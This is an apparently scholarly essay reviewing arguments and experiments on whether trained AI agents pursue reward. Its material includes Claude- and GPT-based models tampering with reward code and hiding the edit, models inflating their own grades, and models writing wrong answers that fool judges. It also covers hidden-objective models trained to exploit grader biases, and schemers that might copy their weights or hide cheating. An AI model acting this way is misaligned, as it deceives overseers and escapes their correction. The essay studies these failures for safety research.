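The argument applies to agents that make long-term plans to reach a goal in an environment they have to learn about. Cohen restates the argument's six assumptions in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. This section compares them with an ordinary question-answering model, which answers one question at a time in text, never observes its reward and stops learning on release.

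| Assumption about an advanced agent | Ordinary answerer |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person | Often meets it |
| It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them | Doubtful, since it has no later questions to plan for |
| It has no strong bias against the camera hypothesis | Probably meets it, having read about graders |
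| It can test the hypotheses cheaply | Fails |
| With a rich enough set of actions, it can probably do anything that theory doesn't rule out | Fails if it can only send text to an automatic checker |
| It can beat a weaker opponent at any game it is possible to win | Has no such game to play within one answer |

The fourth assumption fails most clearly, because the answerer can't observe the result of a test or use it later. Cohen agrees that a short horizon casts serious doubt on this assumption, and that an agent can't run the experiment once it has stopped learning. He also thinks keeping a policy close to human behavior, as developers already do, could break the second assumption. But he expects many developers to want agents that plan over long periods and keep learning. His optimistic estimate of humanity's chance of survival is 61 percent, and only 10 points of that come from the possibility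 that every dangerously advanced agent happens to break an assumption.

A more basic objection is that a trained agent won't form hypotheses about where reward comes from, because it isn't trying to get reward. Cohen conceded that this could be true in chess, where an agent that only tries to win can still collect reward at a superhuman rate. But if developers keep giving an agent unfamiliar video games and let it play each one 50 times, it has to use its early scores to work out what counts as success. Critics who shared Turner's view replied that people manage this by starting with some idea of success and revising it. Cohen answered that this is another description of deliberate reward optimization, and that an agent that used this strategy would try it elsewhere and find that it works there too.

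Cohen is right about the video games, but the last step of his argument needs more support. A model that multiplies reliably gains nothing by treating 17 times 24 as an unfamiliar game, so training would favor that strategy mainly where familiar methods fail. People who chase a high score in a new game don't usually go on to chase reward everywhere. Cohen thinks people are a poor guide, because they have innate desires that reinforcement learning didn't produce. But pretraining gives a language model many tendencies before its first reward, so by that argument the model would be a poor example of a pure reinforcement learner too.

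### Planners and networks that learn to adapt

Gwern Branwen objects that model-free methods such as REINFORCE and PPO are only the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, used when nothing better is available. Gwern thinks Turner treats planners and expert iteration as side issues, although researchers have long expected capable agents to need them. In expert iteration, a slow search finds better moves than a network would choose alone, the network trains to predict those moves, and the improved network then guides the next search.

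DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing itself, searches for the best move using a network's estimates of how good each position is. Gwern and Turner disagree about what it optimizes. Turner argues that these estimates come from past rewards but aren't the reward, so the system might be pursuing a correlate of reward, such as capturing pieces. Gwern replies that search corrects the estimates. If a program overvalues captures, searching further ahead will show that a particular capture loses the game. With enough search, the program's choices converge on those that the true results would favor. Gwern also points out that Go programs of this type gave up territory when they were ahead to make winning more certain, because the reward depended on winning and not on the margin.

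Gwern has the better argument for board games, though a real program can't search forever and a bad estimate can still decide a move. But AlphaZero optimizes a narrow reward. It searches a model that contains only the board and the rules, so search can't find a plan to tamper with the computer that records its wins. Cohen similarly expects an agent that has only seen chessboards to violate his third assumption.

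Gwern's other objection applies even to model-free training. Suppose a network repeatedly chooses between two levers, and the left one gives a reward more often. REINFORCE can train a network with no inputs to pull the left lever. If training stops and the levers' reward rates are swapped, the network keeps pulling left. But a network with memory that receives its past rewards as input and trains through many swaps can learn a strategy of switching levers after a few failures. It can then follow that strategy after training, with no further change to its weights.

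Bayes' rule gives the number of failures to tolerate before concluding that the levers have probably swapped. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80 percent of the time and the bad one 20 percent, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the two have just swapped. Each failure is four times as likely after a swap, so five failures in a row multiply the odds of a swap by 1,024 and make it slightly more likely than not.

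Model-free training, which does no planning, can therefore produce a network that adapts to reward as it acts. But the network must see its rewards to do this, and an ordinary question-answering model doesn't. The network's behavior also doesn't prove that it has a model of the levers, since, as Gwern notes, a one-line rule that counts recent rewards could replace the network.

### Whether future agents will plan for reward

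Steven Byrnes argues in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that people may build human-level AI as model-based reinforcement learning, largely because he thinks human intelligence develops that way. He is pessimistic about the result. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, from April 2025, he examines a plan by the researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton for agents that learn mainly from their own experience. He predicts that it would produce an AI a bit like a human sociopath, which cooperates only while that serves its interests and doesn't care whether people live or die. He is less sure about language models. In his *Self-dialogue*, a debate about rewards of this general kind, even the pessimist finds such rewards less obviously doomed for language models than for brain-like AI.

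Byrnes doesn't think every planner pursues reward. In his account of a brain-like agent, past rewards attach positive or negative value to ideas, and the agent judges a plan by the ideas it contains. If the agent has come to value the idea of trash being in the can, it may plan to put trash there. He therefore expects such an agent to have a weak drive to wirehead by default, but probably not a strong one.

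Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist who also writes about alignment, thinks people optimize reward badly because they roughly add up whichever outcomes come to mind. He expects a smarter agent to optimize it more strictly. Another commenter objected that very rational people often choose what they hold dear over their own reward. Herd's prediction follows almost by definition for an agent that chooses plans by accurately predicting their reward, but it is much less certain for an agent that judges plans by learned values, as in Byrnes's account.

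Turner answers that his 2022 essay analyzed only the model-free case, but that its lesson applies more widely. He would say that a system optimizes reward if most of its optimization comes from explicit search on reward, as in AIXI. Critics reply that the model-free case leaves out the systems people were worried about. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Turner has criticized on this point, describes agents that gradually build up an evaluation of states and actions. One critic thought Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a model of its world and trains a policy inside it, matched Bostrom's description more closely than the methods used on language models. A defender of Turner's view responded that "future algorithms will be different" is an excuse never to learn from present ones, and that the core of the most successful algorithms has changed little in three decades.

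Both sides overemphasize the type of algorithm. Dreamer uses its world model in training, but its finished policy acts without looking ahead. Developers can also add search to a language model without changing its weights.

### Choosing the best of many answers

The simplest such search is best-of-n sampling. The network draws n answers to the same question, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Suppose 20 percent of the network's answers to 17 times 24 are correct, 79 percent are wrong in ordinary ways, and 1 percent are wrong but contain a polished false proof. Suppose also that the reward model ranks all the answers with false proofs first, then all the correct answers, then the ordinary mistakes.

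The system returns a fooling answer whenever it draws at least one, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. It returns a correct answer if it draws no fooling answers and at least one correct one, which has probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.79ⁿ.

| Answers drawn | Returns a fooling answer | Returns a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% |
| 4 | 4% | 57% |
| 16 | 15% | 83% |
| 64 | 47% | 53% |
| 256 | 92% | 8% |

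A small amount of search improves accuracy a lot, because the reward model is good at rejecting ordinary mistakes. Accuracy peaks at 14 draws and then falls, although the average score of the returned answer keeps rising. Someone who tested only with 4 draws would see a large improvement and few signs of trouble.

The network is the same in every row. Each draw has a 1 percent chance of fooling the reward model, whether the system makes one draw or 256, and the network need not represent the score or have it as a goal. The as-if claim about reward is therefore true of the system at n = 64, which reliably picks a high-scoring wrong answer over a correct one, but it need not be true of the network. Drawing more answers also wouldn't find a fooling one if the network never wrote any.

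### Training on the winners

Developers can avoid drawing many answers for each question by training the network to imitate the ones the system returned, a simple form of expert iteration. Suppose the system draws four answers at a time and the network learns to copy the distribution of winners perfectly. A single answer from the new network is then as good, or as misleading, as the best of four from the old one. If the developers repeat the process, the second network matches the best of 16 answers from the original network, and the third matches the best of 64. After three rounds, the network fools the reward model on 47 percent of single draws, without any search.

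Imitating a winner changes the weights in the same direction as REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for the winner and 0 for the other answers. Turner's argument about policy gradients therefore applies to the new network, which may have learned only to write polished false proofs. Gwern describes AlphaZero's network as a cache of its search. The new network is also a cache, and it can go out of date. If the developers replaced the reward model with one that could spot false proofs, the best-of-n system would immediately reject them, but the trained network would keep writing them.

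Training on winners could also strengthen reasoning about the score, just as GRPO could strengthen an opening sentence about the grader. Suppose the sentence "The scorer likes a confident proof" appears in half of the answers that fool the scorer and 1 percent of the others. Even if the sentence has no effect on the score, its share rises from about 1.5 percent of the original network's answers to 24 percent of the winners at n = 64. A network that imitates those winners may also start using that thought to decide what to write. Imitation can therefore make a network habitually write the kind of answer the search selected, or help produce a network that takes the scorer into account when it writes.

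### What the algorithm, the system and the network optimize

Ngo distinguished the target of a training algorithm from the target of the policy it trains, and a system built around that policy can have a target of its own. REINFORCE, for example, can produce either the network that always pulls the left lever or the one that adapts to its rewards. A best-of-n system optimizes a score, but the network inside it may not aim for a high score. Conversely, a network that aims for a high score from the reward model could be used in a system that samples one answer without scoring it.

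Changing the score without retraining helps to tell these cases apart. If developers replace the reward model in a best-of-64 system, the system's choices change at once, but the answers the network generates do not. A training algorithm affects neither until training resumes. Before then, the network's own answers can change in response to the new score only if the network receives information about it, either from its rewards, as the network with memory does, or from a description of its grader.

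## Models that knew about their reward or could set it

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic told a language model that it was going through reinforcement learning and let it open a folder that appeared to hold the code for its own reward. The model almost never changed the code. Turner cited the experiment in 2025 to support his prediction about reward optimizers, but the researchers put more weight on the fact that the model changed the code at all.

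### From flattery to the reward code

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues tested whether a model that learns mild reward hacking will go on to more serious kinds. They trained models based on Claude 2 on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious dishonesty. A model could first earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views, then by praising bad poems that the user planned to submit with a graduate school application. Later it could claim that a checklist was complete when it wasn't, or edit the checklist to hide the unfinished items.

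The last task was only a test, so the model's actions there did not affect its weights. The user asked how many training episodes had taken place. No file contained the answer, but one file contained a simple reward function that always returned the same low score, and another contained a check meant to detect changes to that function.

Hubinger, a co-author, discussed the results with Filan in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024). After training on the earlier tasks, the model changed the reward function and hid the change in about 5 of 10,000 trials. Turner gives a lower rate, 8 in about 33,000. A control model that had skipped the earlier tasks never did this in about 100,000 trials. If those tasks had made no difference, the chance that all eight cases would fall among the trained model's 33,000 trials would be about 1 in 70,000. The effect is almost certainly real for this model, though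 the trials can't show how much a second training run would differ. The earlier tasks increased milder hacking much more. As Filan and Hubinger remembered it, the rate of falsely completing the checklist rose from zero to more than 40 percent.

The authors emphasize that the rate of tampering rose although no one had trained the model to tamper. Turner emphasizes that it stayed close to zero even after training that encouraged hacking, and even though the reward function was obviously broken. Turner has the better argument about what this model wanted. A model that cared mainly about reward, and knew how to change the function, would have changed it in most trials instead of one in several thousand. The observed rate is far below the 70 percent that Turner's 2025 prediction requires.

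The low rate is weaker evidence about more capable models. Hubinger recalled about 30 further trials in which the model tried to change the reward but got the details wrong, and said that models of that generation were reluctant to explore their surroundings. A model that never opened the file, or didn't understand it, had no real opportunity to tamper. The test also gave the model no honest way to complete the task, so it couldn't show whether the model would give up completing a task to get reward.

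In about half of the successful cases of tampering, according to Hubinger, the model wrote out an explicit plan to get as much reward as possible. In others it wrote excuses, such as that the reward function looked unfinished and needed a proper implementation. Hubinger considered the results inconclusive about when a model reasons about reward and when it has learned a looser habit of doing questionable things. The few cases of tampering therefore can't all count as evidence that reward was the model's goal.

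Denison and colleagues also took the model that had finished the whole series and retrained it to behave honestly on the early tasks. This cut the later hacking roughly in half. Hubinger told AXRP that he found the results slightly reassuring overall, because he had expected the hacking to spread further.

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, using expert iteration on nearly the same tasks. When the model had one attempt at each training task, it never later tampered with the reward function. In two of three runs, training stopped early because the model produced too few successful hacks to learn from. The researchers then showed the model its reward after each training attempt and told it to reflect on how to do better. In two of three runs, the resulting model tampered in rare cases, even though the final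 test included no such feedback.

Reflection had a much larger effect on checklist editing, even without any training. Across four OpenAI models, it raised the rate of editing from almost zero to as much as 97 percent, and more capable models generally edited the checklist more often. Like the network with memory that learned to switch levers, these models could adapt to a reward once they saw it. But the researchers had told them to improve their scores, so the result shows that they could pursue reward on request, not that they already had reward as a goal.

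### When the model's own grade is the reward

The reward code in Denison's experiment was a prop, and changing it earned nothing. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave two small models real control over their reward. They used REINFORCE to train Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B under three conditions:

| Condition | What the model writes | What sets the reward |
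|---|---|---|
| Control | An answer | An outside grader |
| Honest | An answer and a grade for it | An outside grader, whatever grade the model gives |
| Selfgrade | An answer and a grade for it | The model's own grade |

One task was to summarize a news article in a sentence. The outside grader scored each summary from 0 to 1 by comparing its wording with a reference summary. Under outside grading, Llama's reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. When Llama's own grade set the reward, the reward rose to nearly 1.0 while accuracy stayed near 0.05.

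Reinforcement alone can produce this result. Suppose a model grades its own answers 0, 0.5 or 1, with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and receives the grade as its reward. Its average reward is 0.55. With that as the baseline, the multipliers for the three grades are −0.55, −0.05 and +0.45, so training moves the model toward giving itself a 1, whether or not it knows that the grade is its reward.

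The answer before the grade gets the same multiplier. If the model grades right and wrong answers alike, the updates to its answers cancel out on average, as they should with coin-flip rewards, and it learns nothing about the task. Once it gives itself a 1 every time, the baseline also rises to 1, and even the random updates disappear. The model has then stopped learning to summarize because its reward no longer depends on how good its summaries are.

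Africa and Ting prove a result that supports the same conclusion. If some action always earns a reward of 1, and honest work earns at most r on average, then the best policy always takes that action and earns at least 1 − r more than honest work. For a model whose honest summaries score 0.20, the gain is 0.80 per answer. The result concerns which policy earns the most, so it supports only the selection claim about reward.

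Mistral still got 75 percent of single-digit sums right while giving itself inflated grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward that add up. But a correct answer earned no extra reward in this condition unless it led the model to give a higher grade. Mistral may have answered correctly just because it could already add single digits and nothing in the training discouraged it.

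The Honest condition separates the effect of the reward from ordinary overconfidence. Despite the condition's name, the model earned nothing for grading itself honestly. On summaries, its grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition. If its accuracy was about 0.20, as under outside grading, its average grade was about 0.75, and control over the reward raised this to about 0.97. That increase would account for 0.22 of the 0.37 difference between the conditions, and the Selfgrade model's lower accuracy would account for the rest. On arithmetic and on judging whether film reviews were positive, where right answers are clearer, the Honest models showed little or no overconfidence.

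An experimenter could test whether a self-grading model had reward as a goal by telling it after training that low grades now earned more reward, then checking whether its grades fell. A model that had only a habit of writing 1 would keep giving that grade. Højmark and colleagues later tried this kind of test on versions of o3 by changing the models' beliefs about their grader.

### Answers that convince the judge

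Developers seldom let a model write down its own reward so directly. More often, they have a model judge whether a finished answer looks correct. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested this on school mathematics problems. A small Qwen3 model wrote several answers to each problem and judged them without an answer key. Zhou then trained it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The share of answers the model judged correct rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were actually correct stayed at about 20 percent.

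This time the answers themselves had changed. When Zhou kept the original judge fixed and showed it only wrong answers, it accepted 65 percent of those written before training and 89 percent of those written afterwards. Judges from the Llama and Gemma families also accepted more of the wrong answers written after training. The model had learned to write wrong answers that looked right, much as the models trained by Wen and colleagues had learned to persuade human graders. When Zhou instead rewarded the model for matching the answer key, accuracy rose by 3 percentage points and the judge's pass rate did not become inflated.

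The gap between a judge's pass rate and true accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, because the pass rate can't exceed 100 percent. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without writing out its reasoning. With reasoning allowed, the model got about 84 percent right and the gap was 9 points. Africa and Ting found that models inflate their grades most on ambiguous tasks, and they think this is because honest work earns less reward there. The limit on the gap could also explain this finding, since a model that gets 5 percent right has far more room for inflation than one that gets 80 percent right.

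The best remedy Zhou found was to make the judge commit to its own answer before comparing it with the one under review. If the answer under review gives 17 times 24 as 418, for example, the judge first works out 408 and then compares the two. A judge that recalculated while it could see the answer accepted 72 percent of wrong answers, while one that committed first accepted about 1 percent.

The problem may not appear in short experiments. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model that trained on its own evaluations became more accurate at first, but with much longer training its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising. Including the correct answer in the evaluator's instructions for 1 percent of the questions prevented the collapse.

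### Small games with a hidden score

A model with no control over its grade can also earn a high reward and fail the task. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid games from 2017, into text. In some of the games, the agent's observed reward differs from a hidden reward that measures what the designers wanted. The prompts showed the model the grid and the possible moves but didn't explain the goal.

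One game is a boat race that gives reward for crossing arrows in the right direction. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models on it with GRPO, and the models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the observed reward reached about 22 while the hidden reward ended near zero. The untrained models had scored badly on both, so training created the gap.

Çağatan and Zhao blame a failure to explore, since the models never tried completing laps and so couldn't learn to. That follows from how policy gradients work, but their results suggest a simpler reason. A larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without training on the game, and its observed reward was only about 24. Laps and the trick earned nearly the same reward, so more exploration might not have helped much.

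They also conclude that language models have a strong prior tendency to maximize reward, but another of their games casts doubt on this. In that game, a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, so an agent that tracked its reward would take the shortcut only when the supervisor was away. The four larger models that they tested without training preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present.

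The game closest to reward tampering lets the agent make tomato plants look watered without watering them. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got an observed reward of 13.3 in this game and a hidden reward of 3.4. But Çağatan and Zhao didn't train any model on it, so their results can't show whether training on reward strengthens tampering. A good hidden score can also be misleading. In a game about accepting shutdown, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it mistook the square that could switch it off for an object to collect.

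### A model that had read about its grader

Reinforcement can explain the inflated grades and the boat race without assuming that the models had any beliefs about a grader. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set out to build a model that did act on such beliefs. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes the model and how four teams of people investigated its hidden goal. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a version based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, along with the training data, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

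The researchers started with synthetic document finetuning, which means training a model on invented texts so that it believes their claims. The documents described 52 supposed biases of reward models. One supposed bias was that reward models score recipes higher if they include chocolate, however badly it fits. *Diff Mining* (2026), which uses a model of this kind to test a method for uncovering hidden objectives, describes the biases as false beliefs that the researchers injected.

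Sheshadri and colleagues then collected the model's answers to ordinary questions. For some of these answers, they instructed the model to maximize its reward-model score and started its response with a plan to exploit the biases. They counted the relevant biases each answer exploited and used DPO to train the model to favor the answers with the highest counts over those with the lowest. A final stage of training taught the model to hide what it was doing.

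To test generalization, the researchers kept five of the biases the model had read about out of the DPO training. They removed every example in which a classifier found that one of the five was relevant or that an answer had exploited it. If chocolate had been one of the five, a model that had learned to do whatever it thought reward models liked would still put chocolate in a hummus recipe, even though training had never rewarded it for doing so. It would have no reason to add chocolate if it had only learned a separate habit for each trained bias.

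For each of the five untrained biases, the researchers wrote 100 questions on which exploiting the bias would clearly make the answer worse. DPO made the model exploit these biases more often. Simple imitation of the high-scoring answers made it exploit the trained biases more and the untrained ones less. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some answers in which an untrained bias was relevant and the model had ignored it. Imitating those answers would teach the model to ignore the bias. DPO would be less likely to teach this, because it learns from the contrast between good and bad answers, and both answers in a pair would probably have ignored the bias.

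The increase under DPO is consistent with the model aiming to please reward models. But the model might instead have taken the documents as a description of how AI systems normally write, and DPO might have taught it to write that way. A further experiment tests more directly whether the model aims to please reward models. The researchers put a new preference, such as one for bullet points, into a news article in the prompt. They attributed it either to a reward model or to someone else, such as a mathematician, and then asked the model about an unrelated article. The model should respond differently in the two cases only if it takes into account whose preference it is.

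In the version based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku, the difference between the two grew by 11 percentage points over training. In the Llama version, it grew only slightly, and the margins of error largely overlapped. The Haiku result is fairly good evidence that training can make a model favor what it believes a reward model prefers, but the Llama result is too weak to support the researchers' statement that their model had internalized such an objective.

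They also looked inside the Llama model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate features. One feature was active both when the model read the invented documents and when it recommended films, gave needless decimal places or exploited several other biases. This suggests that otherwise unrelated behaviors share a mechanism. But the same feature responds to chemistry and other technical writing in the original Llama, and the researchers didn't switch it off to see whether the behaviors stopped. *Diff Mining* finds that "AI" is among the words most strongly associated with the hidden objectives, along with words that hint at individual biases, such as "chocolate". A model that had only learned the subject of the documents might give the same result.

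The Haiku version is probably reward-seeking by the 2026 definition, since it adjusts its answers to what it believes a grader prefers. Exploiting an untrained bias makes the answer worse, so the questions about these biases go beyond style and come closer to Turner's choice between reward and the task. But the result doesn't count against his 2025 prediction, because the researchers deliberately trained the model to behave this way.

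Ordinary training also takes models that have read about graders and rewards them for answers that graders score highly. But developers don't normally give the model a detailed list of the grader's weaknesses, tell it to exploit them, and then select the answers that exploit them most.

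## A coding agent graded by tests: which motives training favors

Anthropic's researchers produced a model that catered to its grader by teaching it a list of the grader's supposed weaknesses and training it to exploit them. Ordinary reinforcement learning might produce a similar motive without these steps. Mallen and Shlegeris make the fullest case for this possibility in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, where they consider an agent that writes programs. Its reward in each episode is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model.

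Mallen and Shlegeris treat the agent's decisions as the combined effect of many cognitive patterns, which are computations in the network. The more the agent's actions would change without a pattern, the more influence that pattern has. Training strengthens the patterns behind high-scoring actions. Predicting the agent's motives therefore requires estimating how well each motive would score and how likely the network was to have it in the first place.

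### One misprinted test

Mallen and Shlegeris draw the consequences of the agent's actions as a causal graph. The program determines how many tests pass and what score the reward model gives. Those determine the reward, and the reward determines how much influence the pattern behind those actions will have when the company deploys the agent. That influence in turn affects other outcomes, such as how much power the AI gains in the long run. Training favors a motive if pursuing its aim also raises the reward.

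Suppose the agent has to write a function that multiplies two numbers. There are ten tests, worth a point each, but one has a misprint and expects 418 for 17 times 24. The reward model adds up to 3 points and overrates long, confident comments. A correct function with short comments passes nine tests and gets 2 points from the reward model, for a total of 11. A function that makes an exception for 17 times 24 and has long, confident comments gets the full 13.

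| What the agent is after | What it writes | Reward | What it might do after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | A correct function | 11 | Write correct functions |
| Reward, or something close to it | The exception and long comments | 13 | Act as if a grader were still there |
| A long-term goal that it can reach only if deployed | The same | 13 | Look for ways to gain power |
| Matching visible tests and writing long comments | The same | 13 | Keep both habits, useful or not |

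Mallen and Shlegeris use the term "fitness-seeker" for an agent that wants reward or something close to it. In their basic graph, reward is the only cause of influence, so an agent that maximizes reward also does as much as it can to preserve its motive.

Mallen and Shlegeris call an agent with a long-term goal that depends on its deployment a schemer. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible in the distant future, for example, needs influence after release, so it needs reward during training. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already distinguished this kind of agent from one that values reward for its own sake in *Scheming AIs* (2023). An AI could seek reward as a means to many things, such as getting its designers raises, but Carlsmith reserves "schemer" for an AI that seeks reward as a route to power, which would help with almost any goal. A schemer may score slightly below the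 maximum because, as Mallen and Shlegeris point out, it might risk its deployment by trying to copy its weights out of the company's control, or mistake a trap for a real opportunity and get caught.

The patchwork of habits, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a kludge, can score just as well without any general goal. But if the agent has no suitable habit for an unfamiliar environment and can still work out what would score well there, training will strengthen the more general motive that led it to work that out. This argument depends on how varied the training is. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that developers may use only a few kinds of grader, in which case a few habits might be enough.

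### Why the intended motive falls behind

An agent that does what the user wants loses 2 points in this example because it ignores the grader's mistakes. If four of the eight attempts in a GRPO group were correct functions and the other four exploited the mistakes, each correct function would get an advantage of −1 and each of the others +1. Christiano raised this point against Turner, and the example applies it to a grader that can be wrong in two ways at once.

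Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures* makes a similar argument about a powerful model that learns many different tasks from human feedback. When the evaluators are wrong about a fact and the model knows better, telling the truth gets less reward than telling them what they believe. Honesty could at best get as much reward as playing the training game, and only if the model could never see in training that dishonesty would get more. More careful evaluators would make fewer mistakes, but the model would still have a reason to exploit those that remained. Cotra expects the model to understand its evaluators at least as well as a student understands how a professor's politics affect grades.

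A lower score doesn't eliminate the intended motive. Developers stop training long before the agent's behavior is optimal, and Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without trying some of the hacks that would have raised their scores. An agent could also keep the intended motive and acquire one small habit, such as matching any test it can see, that recovers most of the lost points.

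Training might even change the agent's beliefs without changing its motive. An agent that wants to please its developers could learn from the misprinted test that they want it to match the tests, even wrong ones. Mallen and Shlegeris contrast this agent with one that has come to want to match the tests. If both agents became convinced that the developers don't want them to match wrong tests, only the first should stop doing so.

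### Reward on the episode, return and influence

"Reward or something close to it" covers several aims. Redwood Research distinguishes an agent that wants reward on the current episode from one that wants a high return on its current action, and from one that wants to keep influencing what the deployed AI does. In basic policy-gradient training, the return on an action at time t is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

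where r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount on later rewards. With γ = 0.5, an action that earns 1 point immediately has a return of 1, while an action that earns 1.5 points a step later has a return of 0.75. An agent that wanted return would choose the immediate point, and an agent that wanted the highest total for the episode would wait. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode. The two aims then lead to the same behavior, and training gives no reason to expect one over the other.

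An agent that wants continued influence would sometimes give up reward. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest an "honest test", in which developers credibly offer the agent a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. An agent that wants only the current reward should accept, even if it knows the developers will then try to train this tendency away. An agent that wants influence should refuse, because it might not be deployed if it accepts. Developers who screen out agents that accept such offers may therefore be left with influence-seeking agents or schemers, as well as agents with the intended motive.

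An agent could also want reward beyond the current episode, for example for every copy of the same model. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, part of his report on scheming, Carlsmith counts a goal as beyond the episode if it extends past the period whose consequences directly affect the training updates. If episodes never affect one another, training may do little to discourage such a goal. But suppose the agent cheats in one episode and can earn reward in another by admitting it. An agent that wants reward for all its copies might hide the cheating so that the developers don't fix the weakness it exploited, and it would then lose the reward for admitting it.

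*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, an essay from March 2026, estimates that 55 percent of near-future models that value reward for its own sake would want it on the current episode. Another 25 percent would want reward beyond the current episode and would behave strategically in training to protect that goal. The remaining 20 percent would want reward beyond the current episode but would not use such a strategy. These percentages are tentative judgments, and no experiment has measured them.

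### What decides between equal scores

Three of the four agents in the table earn 13 points, so reward alone can't determine which of them training favors. Mallen and Shlegeris use the term "implicit priors" for everything else that affects which motive an agent acquires. They compare the result to Bayesian inference, in which a hypothesis that fits the evidence well can still be improbable if it started out very improbable.

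Pretraining is probably the largest influence on current models. It gives them ordinary human ways of approaching a task, and developers add descriptions of the motives they intend. Both favor the intended motive. Mallen and Shlegeris expect pretraining's effect to weaken as reinforcement learning increases.

Simplicity may favor fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges, because a network might need fewer parameters for one goal that works everywhere than for a long list of habits. But this comparison depends on the simplicity of the whole mechanism. An agent with a goal as simple to state as "get reward" also needs a way to work out what earns reward in each environment.

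Speed favors kludges, such as a habit of matching visible tests, because they take little computation, while a schemer has to connect a long-term goal to the present task. A commenter objected that slowness matters only if it lowers reward, and one author agreed that this is true of explicit penalties on long reasoning. But a network also has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of thought it can complete before each token, whatever the reward.

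A count of possible motives favors schemers, because far more long-term goals would lead an agent to seek deployment than there are kinds of fitness-seeking. But suppose there are a thousand such goals and one way to want reward. Scheming is a thousand times as likely only if training is as likely to produce each of those goals as a desire for reward. Another commenter made this objection, saying that a counting argument isn't valid until someone relates it to how neural networks learn.

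Finally, a schemer that spends all of training pursuing reward may become a reward-seeker. Training gives it no occasion to act on the rest of its plan, so it may lose the part of its network that treats reward as a means to another goal.

### Two routes to a passing program

Starting probabilities matter so much because an update depends on how often the agent already uses a pattern. Suppose the agent reasons about its grader in a fraction p of its attempts. Those attempts succeed at rate s₁, and the rest succeed at rate s₂. Success earns 1 point and failure earns 0, so the average reward is

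$$J = p\,s_1 + (1-p)\,s_2$$

Let z be the logit of p, so that p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). When z rises a little, p rises by p(1 − p) times as much. The push that the policy gradient gives to z is therefore

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p)(s_1 - s_2)$$

If s₁ is 0.9 and s₂ is 0.6, the push is about 0.003 when the agent reasons about its grader in 1 percent of attempts, and 0.075 when it does so in half of them. With a step size of 1 and constant success rates, p takes about 360 average updates to rise from 1 to 50 percent. The rise from 1 to 2 percent takes nearly half of those updates, so an observer could watch for a long time and conclude that nothing was happening.

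Real training is also noisier than this average. At p = 0.01, about 92 percent of groups of eight attempts contain no reasoning about the grader, so training on those groups can't directly reinforce it.

The push disappears if ordinary skill catches up. If s₂ rises toward 0.9 and the gap between the two rates halves every 100 updates, p levels off at about 1.7 percent. If the gap halves every 300 updates instead, p reaches about 94 percent. How fast the agent learns to program normally therefore determines whether it ends up thinking about its grader almost never or almost always.

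In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analyze any number of routes. If the agent uses route i with probability wᵢ, and that route earns rᵢ on average, the push on its logit is

$$w_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where r̄ is the average over all routes. They prove that under this rule the routes with less than the highest reward eventually disappear. They also prove that if two routes tie for the highest reward and a worse one exists, the more common of the two gains on the other. Training can therefore turn a small initial preference for one motive into a large one, although the reward never distinguished between them.

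*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, published in July 2026 by the research group Geodesic, applies the same rule to cheating. In its model, honest work succeeds on 80 percent of tasks and a hack always succeeds. Suppose the agent starts by working honestly in 30 percent of attempts, hacking in 1 percent, and doing something that always fails in the rest. The average reward is 0.25, so the push toward honest work is 0.3 × 0.55, or 0.165, and the push toward the hack is only 0.01 × 0.75, or 0.0075. The agent therefore learns honest work first. Once it has stopped making the attempts that always fail, hacking is the only approach that scores above average, and with enough further training it replaces honest work. Geodesic also found that when training is short, random sampling can lead runs with the same starting point to different outcomes.

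Barzdukas and colleagues tested how training selects among routes in a real model, though they had to build the routes themselves. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. At first, the model chose each character about half the time. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on questions labeled A, rewarding only correct answers. After that, it chose Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on questions labeled A and fell from 40 percent to zero on those labeled B, although only the labels differed.

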